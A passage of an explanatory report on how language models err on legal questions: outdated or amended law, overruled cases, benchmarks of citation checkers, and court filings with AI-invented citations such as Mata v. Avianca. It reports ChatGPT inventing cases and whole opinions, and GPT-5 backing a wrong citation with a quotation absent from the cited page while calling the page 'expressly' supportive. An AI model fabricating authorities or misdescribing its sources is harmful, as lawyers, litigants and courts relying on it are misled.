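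Article numbers are hard to recall because a model can't work out from the content of a rule on data transfers that it is Article 29. On the answerable questions about Saudi law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. The scores may understate how well the models knew the content of the law, but someone who copied one of these wrong citations into a compliance document would still be citing the wrong article.

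### What could explain the differences?

The amount of training text is the best-supported explanation, although none of these studies could measure it. Far more companies write about the GDPR than about the Saudi law. The Sydney results show a similar difference. The models made errors 39% of the time when they cited Australia's Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in all 32 answers that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales.

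This also suggests that a citywide average can be misleading. The error rate on employment questions was similar in Sydney (41%) and Los Angeles (43%), but on housing questions it was 79% in Sydney and 55% in Los Angeles. A user in Sydney would learn more from knowing which act governs their problem than from the city's average.

Population alone is a poor guide to the amount of text. Curran and colleagues point out that California has 39 million people and New South Wales 8 million. But England has more people than California, and the models did worse on London. Similarly, in the 2023 test of American federal courts, the models didn't give better answers about the D.C. Circuit despite its influence.

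The language of the question seems to matter little. Alrajeh asked every question in both Arabic and English, and the differences were small and went in both directions. GPT-OSS-120B was right 64% of the time in Arabic and 55% in English, and Nemotron was right 58% of the time in Arabic and 63% in English. Error rates also differed between Los Angeles, London and Sydney, which share a language. The effect of the language a law is written in is harder to rule out, because that language almost always changes with the country.

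Whether a country's lawyers rely on codes or on precedent could matter too. In Japan, precedents were false far more often than laws, and a model may be more reliable for a country whose lawyers mostly cite articles of a code. But this can't explain the gap between the three cities, because the models cited statutes, codes or regulations in 88.5% of those answers and case law in 1.4%. How the legislation is organized may have contributed to the gap. Across all the scenarios, the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. California's few large codes probably appear in many documents, which would make each one easier to learn.

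Free access to court decisions is a plausible cause of differences in reliability between countries, but these studies did not test it. Ukraine has a public register with tens of millions of decisions, but Ovcharov checked only citations of legislation. The Japanese study did check precedents, but it included no country with freer access to decisions for comparison. A useful experiment would be to ask the same models about precedents from two countries with similar legal systems, only one of which publishes most of its decisions.

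Search may remove much of the disadvantage models have with little-known laws, because they no longer have to remember the text. In tests by Das and colleagues, every system could search the text, and six of the eight made unsupported claims in a smaller share of answers about Luxembourg's civil code than about the GDPR. The questions on the two laws weren't equally hard, so this isn't proof, but the better systems showed no obvious disadvantage on the small country's law.

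### Law that changed after training

A model can't have learned an amendment that postdates its training data. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests this with German statutes. One of its questions concerns a tenant who emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. Before January 1, 2025, such an objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. A model that has learned only the old rule will wrongly answer that the objection is invalid.

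Gemini 3 Pro drafted 697 questions, and legal experts accepted 312. Of these, 115 depend on amendments made after November 1, 2024, by which time the training data of the models tested on these questions had ended. The other 197 concern past events to which an older version of the law still applies. The table shows how often each model reached the fully correct outcome. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with an expert's on a sample. In the last column, the system took the date from the question and searched only the statute versions in force on that date. Where the two search methods gave different results, the table shows both.

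| Questions | Model | From memory | Web search | Search limited by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law (115) | GPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| New law (115) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older law, one provision (113) | GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older law, one provision (113) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Older law, one provision (113) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |
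| Older law, several provisions (84) | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57–62% |
| Older law, several provisions (84) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74–79% |
| Older law, several provisions (84) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39–45% |

Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of those right. Answering from memory, both models did worse than that on the new law, presumably because they applied the old rule, which gives the opposite answer. Neither model's legal reasoning was fully correct on any of the 115 questions.

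The memory scores are somewhat too low. The models had instructions to answer only from the legal texts provided and to say so if the information wasn't sufficient, but the memory test provided no texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions, which was arguably what the instructions required. Excluding those questions would raise its score from 24% to about 30%.

Web search helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a lot and GPT-5.1 only a little. Both models are now more than a generation old, and newer ones may search better. ChatGPT did best on the newest material in the July 2025 comparison with lawyers, and Claude Fable 5.1 handled recent changes well in the September 2026 tax test. But search does not help when the model relies on an outdated page.

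Sometimes a search finds the amending act but not the amended statute, so the model has to make the changes itself, such as replacing a phrase or deleting a sentence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, a 2026 paper on checking whether documents are current, cites an experiment in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. An inexact text can still state the rule correctly, so these figures don't measure how often the models got the rule wrong.

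Replacing a whole code creates another problem, because the new code reuses the old article numbers. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) compares Vietnam's labor codes of 2012 and 2019. Of the 178 article numbers that appear in both, 155 now have largely different text. Annual leave, for example, moved from Article 111 to Article 113, and Article 111 now covers weekly breaks. If a model cites Article 111 for annual leave, checking that the article exists won't catch the error.

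### Older law that still governs

Courts generally judge a dispute under the law in force when the relevant events happened. A question about a contract from 2016 may therefore depend on a statute that the legislature has since replaced.

Models might favor old law, because people have had longer to write about it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions, some dating back to 1935, and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that parliament has since amended or repealed. A model that learned the law from old judgments would therefore learn many outdated rules.

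Yet on disputes that span a change in the law, models tend to make the opposite mistake. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the old statutes and half the new code. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases, and asked which provisions applied. The score for each case was

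$$\frac{\text{provisions for which the model chose the right version}}{\text{provisions chosen by the court, the model or both}}.$$

Suppose the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law. A model that names one of them correctly but gives the Civil Code version of the other scores one half. If it also adds an irrelevant article, it scores one third.

All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the new code where the old law governed. The researchers balanced the two kinds of case, so an average over both would be a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary disputes, where the share of old-law cases shrinks every year.

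Lack of knowledge seems to explain only part of the models' errors on old-law cases. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models were right at least 88% of the time. They also correctly answered at least 80% of multiple-choice questions about when the new code applies to earlier events. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law is retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to 47%, GPT-5.4's from 24% to 42%, and Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to 10%. The researchers conclude that the models have enough knowledge but apply the newer law by default.

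The reminder takes little effort to add and is probably worth including in any question about past events. But the main experiment used it only on old-law cases, where steering a model away from the new code can only help. A model that avoided the new code too often could lose points on the other half of the cases, where the new code applies.

The conclusion about knowledge also depends on the use of multiple-choice questions, which are easier than recalling the right version of a law unaided. In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another test on Chinese law, the best models were right 93% of the time when asked whether a given version of a statute was in force on a given date. When models had to name the version themselves, the best score was 61%. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the first task from 67% to 91% but left it at about 60% on the second. So at least some of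 the errors probably do come from gaps in memory.

In the German study, Prior and colleagues split their older-law questions by date. From memory, the models did only slightly better on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones. With web search, they did 20 to 24 percentage points better on the later events. The researchers suggest that web search tends to return current versions of statutes, which would bias a model toward newer law even if its memory did not.

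### How much does the wrong version matter?

France's standard corporate tax rate fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, all under the same article number. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about past values like these in French tax law. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory, 2.7% when they could search only the current tax code, and 98.3% when they could search every version by date.

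The two low scores give almost no information about how often models fail on French tax law, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that all eleven models had failed in four attempts each, and in 208 of the 209 cases made sure that the current text didn't contain the answer. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows the models can read the right version when a system finds it. Finding it was easier than usual, though, since 84% of the questions mentioned the article number.

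The Thai benchmark better shows how much the version of the law matters in more typical disputes, because the researchers didn't require the answer to depend on it. In one case from 2014, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a payment from the social security fund. The section in force at the time didn't include siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. When a model was given the current section, its answer was that the sister should get the money. With the old section, the same model's answer matched the court's decision that she shouldn't.

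Akarajaradwong and colleagues repeated this comparison with 13 open models on 1,670 cases, supplying the sections the court had cited. Where parliament had amended the law since the decision, giving the models the current text lowered the score by 0.25 points out of 10. The score fell by 0.45 points in the 428 cases where the amendment had changed the relevant rule, and didn't fall in the 331 where only the wording had changed. Where parliament had repealed the law, the loss was 0.79 points.

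These losses are modest and mostly reflect worse reasoning, with a smaller effect on outcomes. In cases under amended law, the models agreed with the court 57.6% of the time when given the current text and 59.2% when given the text in force at the time. For repealed law, the figures were 53.9% and 58.4%. Stronger models lost more, up to 1.35 points on repealed law, probably because weaker models make so many other mistakes that the right text helps them less.

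The wrong version of the law is also hard to notice. Where the rule had changed, the models' citations matched the court's almost as well with the current text as with the old one, because the section number was usually the same. Letting the models run their own searches of the law in force at the time recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law compared with searching only current law, but it recovered nothing for models that rarely searched.

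### Overruled cases

Case law goes out of date when a later court overrules it, but the old opinion usually stays online unchanged. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether models can recognize an overruling when they read one. They gave five models the full text of 236 US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier cases. The median length of these decisions was about 17,600 words.

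Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73% of the time, and GPT-5 71%, when asked which case or cases the decision had overruled. Some of the answers marked wrong were partly right. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, for example, and a model that named only one got no credit. In other errors, the model named a case that the opinion only discussed or didn't mention.

GPT-5 did much worse on older decisions. It was right on 82% of those since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35% of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell much less, from 75% to 72% and then 65%. The oldest group has only 17 decisions, of which GPT-5 got six right and Gemini eleven.

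In a simpler test, the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 correctly said yes 75% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 42% of the time and answered "unknown" in 131 of the 236 cases. Gemini had often named the overruled case without being given it, so its low score probably reflects a tendency to withhold answers more than a failure to understand. When the researchers asked instead whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models were right every time, but they could have managed that just by comparing the dates.

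A lawyer usually faces a harder version of this problem. They have the old case and need to know whether any later court has overruled it, so the model must remember or find the later decision. The 2023 and 2024 tests found ChatGPT 4 and Lexis+ AI unreliable on overruled cases. Both systems are now old, and the test by Zhang and colleagues can't show whether newer ones are better at finding or remembering the overruling decision, because it always supplied that decision.

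## Can software catch false legal citations and claims?

Asking a model the same question several times can suggest that an answer is wrong, as in the study of three cities, but confirming the error requires a source. Software can look up whether a cited case exists, which requires little more than a good database, and free tools already do this fairly well. Checking whether the case says what the writer claims is harder because the software has to read the opinion, and models' scores on this task vary greatly from one test to another.

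### Looking up a citation

The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Its Citation Lookup page takes one citation at a time and shows the matching case (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Developers can check whole documents with an automated version, which covered nearly ten million citations at launch (Free Law Project, *Citation Lookup API*, 2024) and now covers more than 18 million.

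Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* finds everything in a text that looks like a case citation and searches a database for the volume, the reporter (the series of books that prints the decisions) and the page. The search may find a matching case or no match. The citation may also name a reporter that doesn't exist, as in "33 Umbrella 422", or be ambiguous, like "1 H. 150", which fits cases from both Ohio and Hawaii. Each request can include up to 250 citations and about 50 pages of text. The tool doesn't look up statutes or law journals, so it can't catch an invented statute.

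A match means only that the database has a case at that volume and page, so someone still has to compare the names.

A failed lookup is even less conclusive, because about a tenth of the real citations in older appellate briefs also fail. At that rate, if 2% of a brief's citations are invented, only about one failed lookup in six involves an invented case. A lawyer with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can quickly confirm that most of the others are real. Shortened citations can also fail. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a search for "130 S. Ct. at 608-09" found nothing because those pages are in the middle of an opinion. Searching for the opinion's first page, 599, found the case.

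Some commercial checkers use the same database. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a product that extracts the citations from an uploaded brief and matches them against CourtListener. The product presumably has the same gaps. In promoting it, LawDroid's chief executive cited Stanford research as showing that AI tools may fabricate citations up to 88% of the time. That figure appears to be Llama 2's error rate in the 2023 test, which covered many kinds of question and did not include commercial legal products.

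Clearbrief, a paid product, also checks quotations and scores how well each sentence matches its cited source. It uses several commercial databases, but users have to upload cases that are available only on Westlaw, according to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025).

Looking up a case on CourtListener also doesn't reveal whether a later court has overruled it. Lawyers use commercial citators such as KeyCite to check this. Free Law Project is building a free one, and Hicks says more than 80 volunteer legal experts have helped create a benchmark to test it.

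### Finding the errors in a brief

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test both kinds of checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted the five kinds of citation error described earlier into half of them. A typical excerpt has two citations. They also added the 300 model-written holdings from the 2023 study that they had checked by hand, most of which were wrong. The checker has to find every false passage in an excerpt without flagging sound ones.

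The researchers tested five models on 390 of these items, with and without tools. With tools, a model could take up to 30 steps to look up citations, open and search opinions on CourtListener, and search the web. The model kept a running list of the citations it considered correct, false or undecided. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with web search and access to CourtListener.

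They summarized the results with the F1 score, where precision $P$ is now the share of flags that are real errors and recall $R$ is the share of real errors that the model flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Model | Recall, no tools | Recall, with tools | Precision, with tools | F1, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |
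| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% |

The paper's abstract gives only the recall and F1 score for GPT-5, which sound respectable. But together they determine the precision:

$$P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.550\times0.844}{2\times0.844-0.550}\approx 41\%.$$

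This agrees with the paper's reported 40.8%, so about six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. The published percentages imply that the test items contained 314 errors, and that GPT-5 caught 265 of them and raised about 385 false alarms, or roughly one per item.

Tools raised every model's recall but lowered precision for Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Qwen models. Claude Opus 4.8 had by far the highest precision, though it missed more than a third of the errors. None of these models is among the strongest in use today.

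The next table shows the share of each kind of error that three of the models caught when using tools.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores on non-existent cases probably overstate how well the software catches invented citations. The researchers made up these citations using reporters that don't exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". But a chatbot can also invent a case in a real reporter, and a failed lookup wouldn't show whether the case was invented or was real but missing from CourtListener.

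The scores for misrepresented content may also be too high. In the full benchmark, 258 of the 416 items of this kind are holdings that models got wrong in the 2023 study. The benchmark includes 300 holdings from that study in total, so a checker that rejected all of them without reading anything would be right 86% of the time.

By my count from the percentages, GPT-5 missed 25 wrong pages, 22 misrepresentations and two altered quotations. It missed more than a third of these because it ran out of steps, and another 31% because of lapses such as finishing before checking every citation. GPT-5 used 15.3 steps per item on average, and in about 40% of items it looked up the same citation more than once. A higher step limit might help, but whole briefs would need far more steps than excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

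The checking unexpectedly turned up more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". The researchers corrected the answer key so that catching these mistakes would count as a success.

### What a flag means in an ordinary brief

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, since the researchers wanted plenty of errors to test. Most briefs presumably have far fewer, which makes each flag less likely to be right. If $\pi$ is the share of citations with an error, $R$ is recall and $f$ is the number of false alarms per sound citation, then

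$$P=\frac{R\pi}{R\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

The published scores imply that $f$ is about 0.40 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.8. This is approximate, because a checker can flag a citation and its quotation separately. If recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, precision falls as follows:

| Share of citations with an error | GPT-5's precision | Claude Opus 4.8's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
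| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In a set of 1,000 citations with 50 wrong ones, GPT-5 would flag about 42 of the wrong ones and raise 380 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.8 would flag about 31 and raise 61 false alarms. A lawyer rechecking every flagged citation would recheck around two-fifths of the set with GPT-5. With Claude, the lawyer would recheck under a tenth but miss about 19 errors.

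Citations that the models didn't flag would still be more reliable than average. Their error rate would be a little over 1% with GPT-5 and about 2% with Claude, compared with 5% for all citations. That could help a court clerk decide which filings to examine first, but a lawyer who has to vouch for every citation would still need to read the unflagged cases. The remaining errors would also tend to be wrong pages and misrepresented holdings, which are hard to notice.

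### Missing pages and paywalled cases

Some errors are hard to check because the necessary text isn't freely available. In the May 2026 version of their study, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong page numbers. In a blog post, they attributed the low rate to page numbers missing from free databases rather than to the model's ability.

The revised study partly supports that explanation. The tools now show where each printed page begins, when the database has that information, and GPT-5's recall on wrong pages rose to 52.8%. Its overall precision fell from 47.6% to 40.8%, perhaps partly because it could now raise false alarms about pages. Other things also changed between the versions, so the page numbers may not explain all of the improvement.

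But access can't be the only problem. Liu and colleagues found that 19.9% of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. If access were the only problem, GPT-5 should have caught around 80% of the wrong pages.

Claude Opus 4.8's 3.6% is hard to interpret. The model was given a shorter prompt that apparently left out the instructions on checking page numbers, so it may not have checked them.

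Paywalls also cause false alarms. The test items include 132 real citations that a CourtListener lookup can't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 11%. The better models looked for other evidence. When GPT-5 couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations in similar ways and left 33 undecided.

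Claude often searched for the opinion's content and accepted the citation if it found the case, without checking the Westlaw number. This method could miss an error like one in a real Pennsylvania filing, where the Westlaw number given for *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* belonged to a different case.

Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers are the most likely to rely on AI for drafting and the least likely to have a Westlaw or Lexis subscription. Canada has a free central database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of cases decided after 2001. One Canadian tribunal said a simple search there is enough to check whether a case exists. But CanLII doesn't allow automated access, according to the researchers' blog post, so an AI agent can't run that search.

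### Checking one claim against the opinion

Demir and Canbaz gave each model the full opinion, so it didn't have to search for it. Their benchmark, PARCEL, has 3,396 claims about 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. Each claim is written like the short explanation that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A quarter of the claims are supported by the opinion, half contradict it, and a quarter add something it doesn't mention.

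A model wrote the supported claims from the opinions, using examples from real briefs as a guide. The false claims are altered versions of the supported ones. Some reverse the outcome or attribute the majority's holding to a dissent. Others add a procedural detail or a relevant precedent that does not appear in the opinion.

The last two columns show how often each model wrongly accepted a false claim as supported.

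| Model | Accuracy | Accepted contradicted claims | Accepted claims the opinion doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

On average, the models accepted 15.4% of claims that the opinion didn't mention and 4.3% of those it contradicted. Llama accounts for much of the difference, but without it the models still accepted 9.9% of the unmentioned claims. The gap makes sense because a model can spot a contradiction by finding one passage, but it has to check the whole opinion to rule out any support. Gemini 3 Flash did almost equally well on both, so not every model has this weakness.

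Claims that added a precedent were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 72%, compared with 81% for added details. Llama again lowered the average, getting only 24% right. Demir and Canbaz call the added precedents phantom citations, but they can be real cases, so looking them up wouldn't necessarily expose the error. Searching the opinion for the precedent's name should catch most of them.

Some of the errors were harmless. One claim said an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gave only the number of the traffic law, so the correct label was "not found". Many models labeled the claim as supported, presumably because they knew what that law covers. A lawyer might well accept the claim too, but a strict checker should flag that the wording isn't in the opinion.

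Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since at least one of the seven was right on all but eight claims. But a simple majority vote probably wouldn't help much. On 158 claims, at least four models were wrong, so requiring a majority for the right label would give an accuracy of about 95%, lower than Gemini 3 Flash's 97%. That model may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to extract the example claims from real briefs and may also have used it to write the test claims.

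### Why the scores are so far apart

Checking looks nearly solved in PARCEL but unreliable in LePhantomCite. The biggest difference may be in false alarms. The models tested in PARCEL rejected about 2% of supported claims on average, while GPT-5 raised about 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations in LePhantomCite. PARCEL gives the checker the right opinion and one claim to check. In LePhantomCite, the checker has to find each opinion, work out which statement each citation is meant to support, and also check the page and exact wording.

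PARCEL's supported claims are summaries that a model wrote directly from the opinion, so they should match it closely. But lawyers often cite a case by analogy, or for a point it makes only indirectly. A checker can easily mistake a loose but acceptable citation for a false one.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) helps separate these explanations. Verma had 14 model configurations judge about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, one at a time. The models received the cited page, or the full opinion if the citation gave no page. As in PARCEL, they didn't have to search for anything, but here the writing came from real judges and lawyers.

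GPT-5 wrongly rejected 12% of the valid citations from opinions and 14% of those from briefs. Other models ranged from 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 on opinions to 52% for GPT-4o-mini on briefs. GPT-5's rates are far below its rate in LePhantomCite, so supplying the source and isolating the citation probably helps a lot. They are also well above the average in PARCEL, which suggests that real legal writing is harder to check than summaries, though this comparison is rough because PARCEL didn't include GPT-5.

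When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error at least 93% of the time. When only the page number was wrong, they detected it 37% to 61% of the time in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim. Three legal analysts who labeled a small sample agreed with the intended answers 84% to 88% of the time.

In one example, a citation gave page 371 of an opinion as the source of a quotation about reading statements in context. The quotation is on page 364, and page 371 is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified its answer with a quotation that isn't on page 371. For about two-thirds of the page errors GPT-5 missed, its explanation falsely described the page as "expressly" or "explicitly" supporting the claim.

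Stricter instructions helped the models catch more wrong pages but also led them to flag more valid citations. Verma told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. On court opinions, the share of wrong pages GPT-5 caught rose from 56% to 69%, while its false alarms rose from 12% to 17% of valid citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of wrong pages, up from 59%, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best tradeoff, catching 52% of wrong pages, up from 37%, while its false alarms rose from 4% to 5%.

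Ordinary software could catch many of these errors without relying on a model's judgment. Most of the wrong-page examples contain a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words weren't on the cited page. A program that searched the page for the quotation could have flagged them, as long as it allowed for brackets, omissions and scanning errors.

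## What do the errors found in court filings show?

A free lookup exposes most invented cases, but filings that cite them keep reaching judges. The resulting court decisions are the largest body of evidence on errors that people using AI failed to catch. They record who was caught and for what, but we can't use them to measure how often models make mistakes.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the counts that followed

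In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers opposing the airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim asked ChatGPT for precedents because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that don't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the cases after they were challenged.

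Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis added the fake opinion's text to their databases, with links to its citations, and removed it a few days later.

Most other counts draw on *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and discussed the AI use in more than a passing reference. It also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The material can be something other than a citation, as in the earliest entry, where a Brazilian lawyer sent an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT. *Mata* made the problem famous, but the database lists four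 earlier incidents, in Brazil, Australia, Britain and Maine.

Liu and colleagues at Princeton combined filings they found themselves with Charlotin's data to build a collection of more than 1,000 filings with false citations. Because of this overlap, the collection isn't independent confirmation of Charlotin's database, and adding the two totals would count many cases twice.

The British count uses a looser standard. Matthew Lee, a barrister, reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that his list reached 100 entries in late October 2026. It includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors along with related false citations, and Lee warns that some entries may concern the same judgment. In February 2025, he knew of only two or three British cases and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

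US entries in Charlotin's database rose fastest in 2025. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts 11 for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to July 27. The daily average for 2026 was therefore more than twice that for 2025.

The database seems to have grown at a constant pace during 2026, although Langham calls this a rapid acceleration. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). According to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, it had 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10. It therefore grew by about five entries a day in both periods. US entries also grew steadily, by a little over three a day since January. These figures depend partly on when Charlotin added each decision, so they could hide some variation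 in when courts issued them.

### Who filed them, and what was wrong

Most of the people caught filing these errors had no lawyer. In the next table, the US columns are calculated from Langham's counts, and the UK column shows Lee's provisional classification.

| Who was responsible | US, 2025 (524) | US, 2026 to July 27 (668) | UK, to October 2026 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 59% | 61% | 64% |
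| Lawyers | 40% | 38% | 18% |
| Others, mixed or unclear | 2% | 1% | 18% |

The lower British figure for lawyers may partly reflect how Lee sorted the entries. Lee counted lawyers representing themselves as self-represented, and the last row includes material that an adviser prepared for someone without a lawyer. The choice of court also matters, because Employment Tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer, account for 45 of the 100 entries.

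We can't tell from the table whether self-represented litigants make more mistakes with AI than lawyers do, because we don't know how many filings each group wrote with AI. Lee also cautions against reading the British figures as comparative error rates.

Judges and other officials also appear in the data, but rarely. Langham counts four US entries involving judges in 2025 and four more in the first seven months of 2026. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California case from May 2026 in which the appeals court reversed the judgment. Vaquill counts government lawyers together with other lawyers, so there is no separate total for officials.

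Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's table in late May 2026, 42 involved fabricated material, usually a court case. Twenty-eight involved a misrepresented source and 14 a false quotation, and many entries listed more than one kind of error. Only one listed misrepresentation alone. In the 2024 test of commercial research products, by contrast, misreading real law seemed to be the typical error.

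Part of the difference may be that people mostly file text from chatbots that answered from memory, which are more likely to invent cases. I suspect detection also matters, because a misstated holding takes longer to catch than an invented case, and a clerk may only check holdings after an invented case has raised suspicion. If so, filings contain many more misrepresented cases than the database suggests.

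The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries from October, or 68%. Each country's count depends on who is looking for errors there, so this share doesn't show that American filers are especially careless. Six of the 50 entries from May were Canadian, and Charlotin credits all six to one source, Courtready, without which Canada might have had none.

### A Crown Prosecution Service case with no known cause

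The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for a rape he allegedly committed when he was 11. The High Court in London heard a challenge to that decision in autumn 2026. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the prosecutor's written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. Both sides agreed that no such case exists.

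The prosecutor said the citation should have been to *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal principles in the record didn't come from that case either. The judges called the explanation unsatisfactory but ruled that the false citation made no difference, because the issue was whether the principles were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The boy's counsel accepted that several of the principles weren't controversial. The judges rejected the criticisms of the others and dismissed the challenge.

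The court didn't explain how *R v J* got into the record. A chatbot could have invented it, or a person could have misremembered the name and date. The CPS had said more about *Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiova*, a July case in which the High Court upheld orders to extradite two people to Romania. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the CPS said generative AI may have been the immediate source of the false authorities, but blamed a human failure to check them.

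People invented citations before language models existed. Liu and colleagues point to a 2009 court order in Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation, though they say such cases used to be rare. A few of the false citations now attributed to AI could therefore be human mistakes or inventions. This probably doesn't affect the overall findings much, since nearly all the growth in false citations came after chatbots became popular.

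### *United States v. Farris* and the tools people name

*United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 Sixth Circuit case, concerned false quotations in briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the court held that citing real authorities did not excuse them, because lawyers must also verify what they say about those authorities. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

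Looking up each case name and citation would have revealed no errors in these briefs. That makes *Farris* a useful exception in the database, where the errors usually include an invented case.

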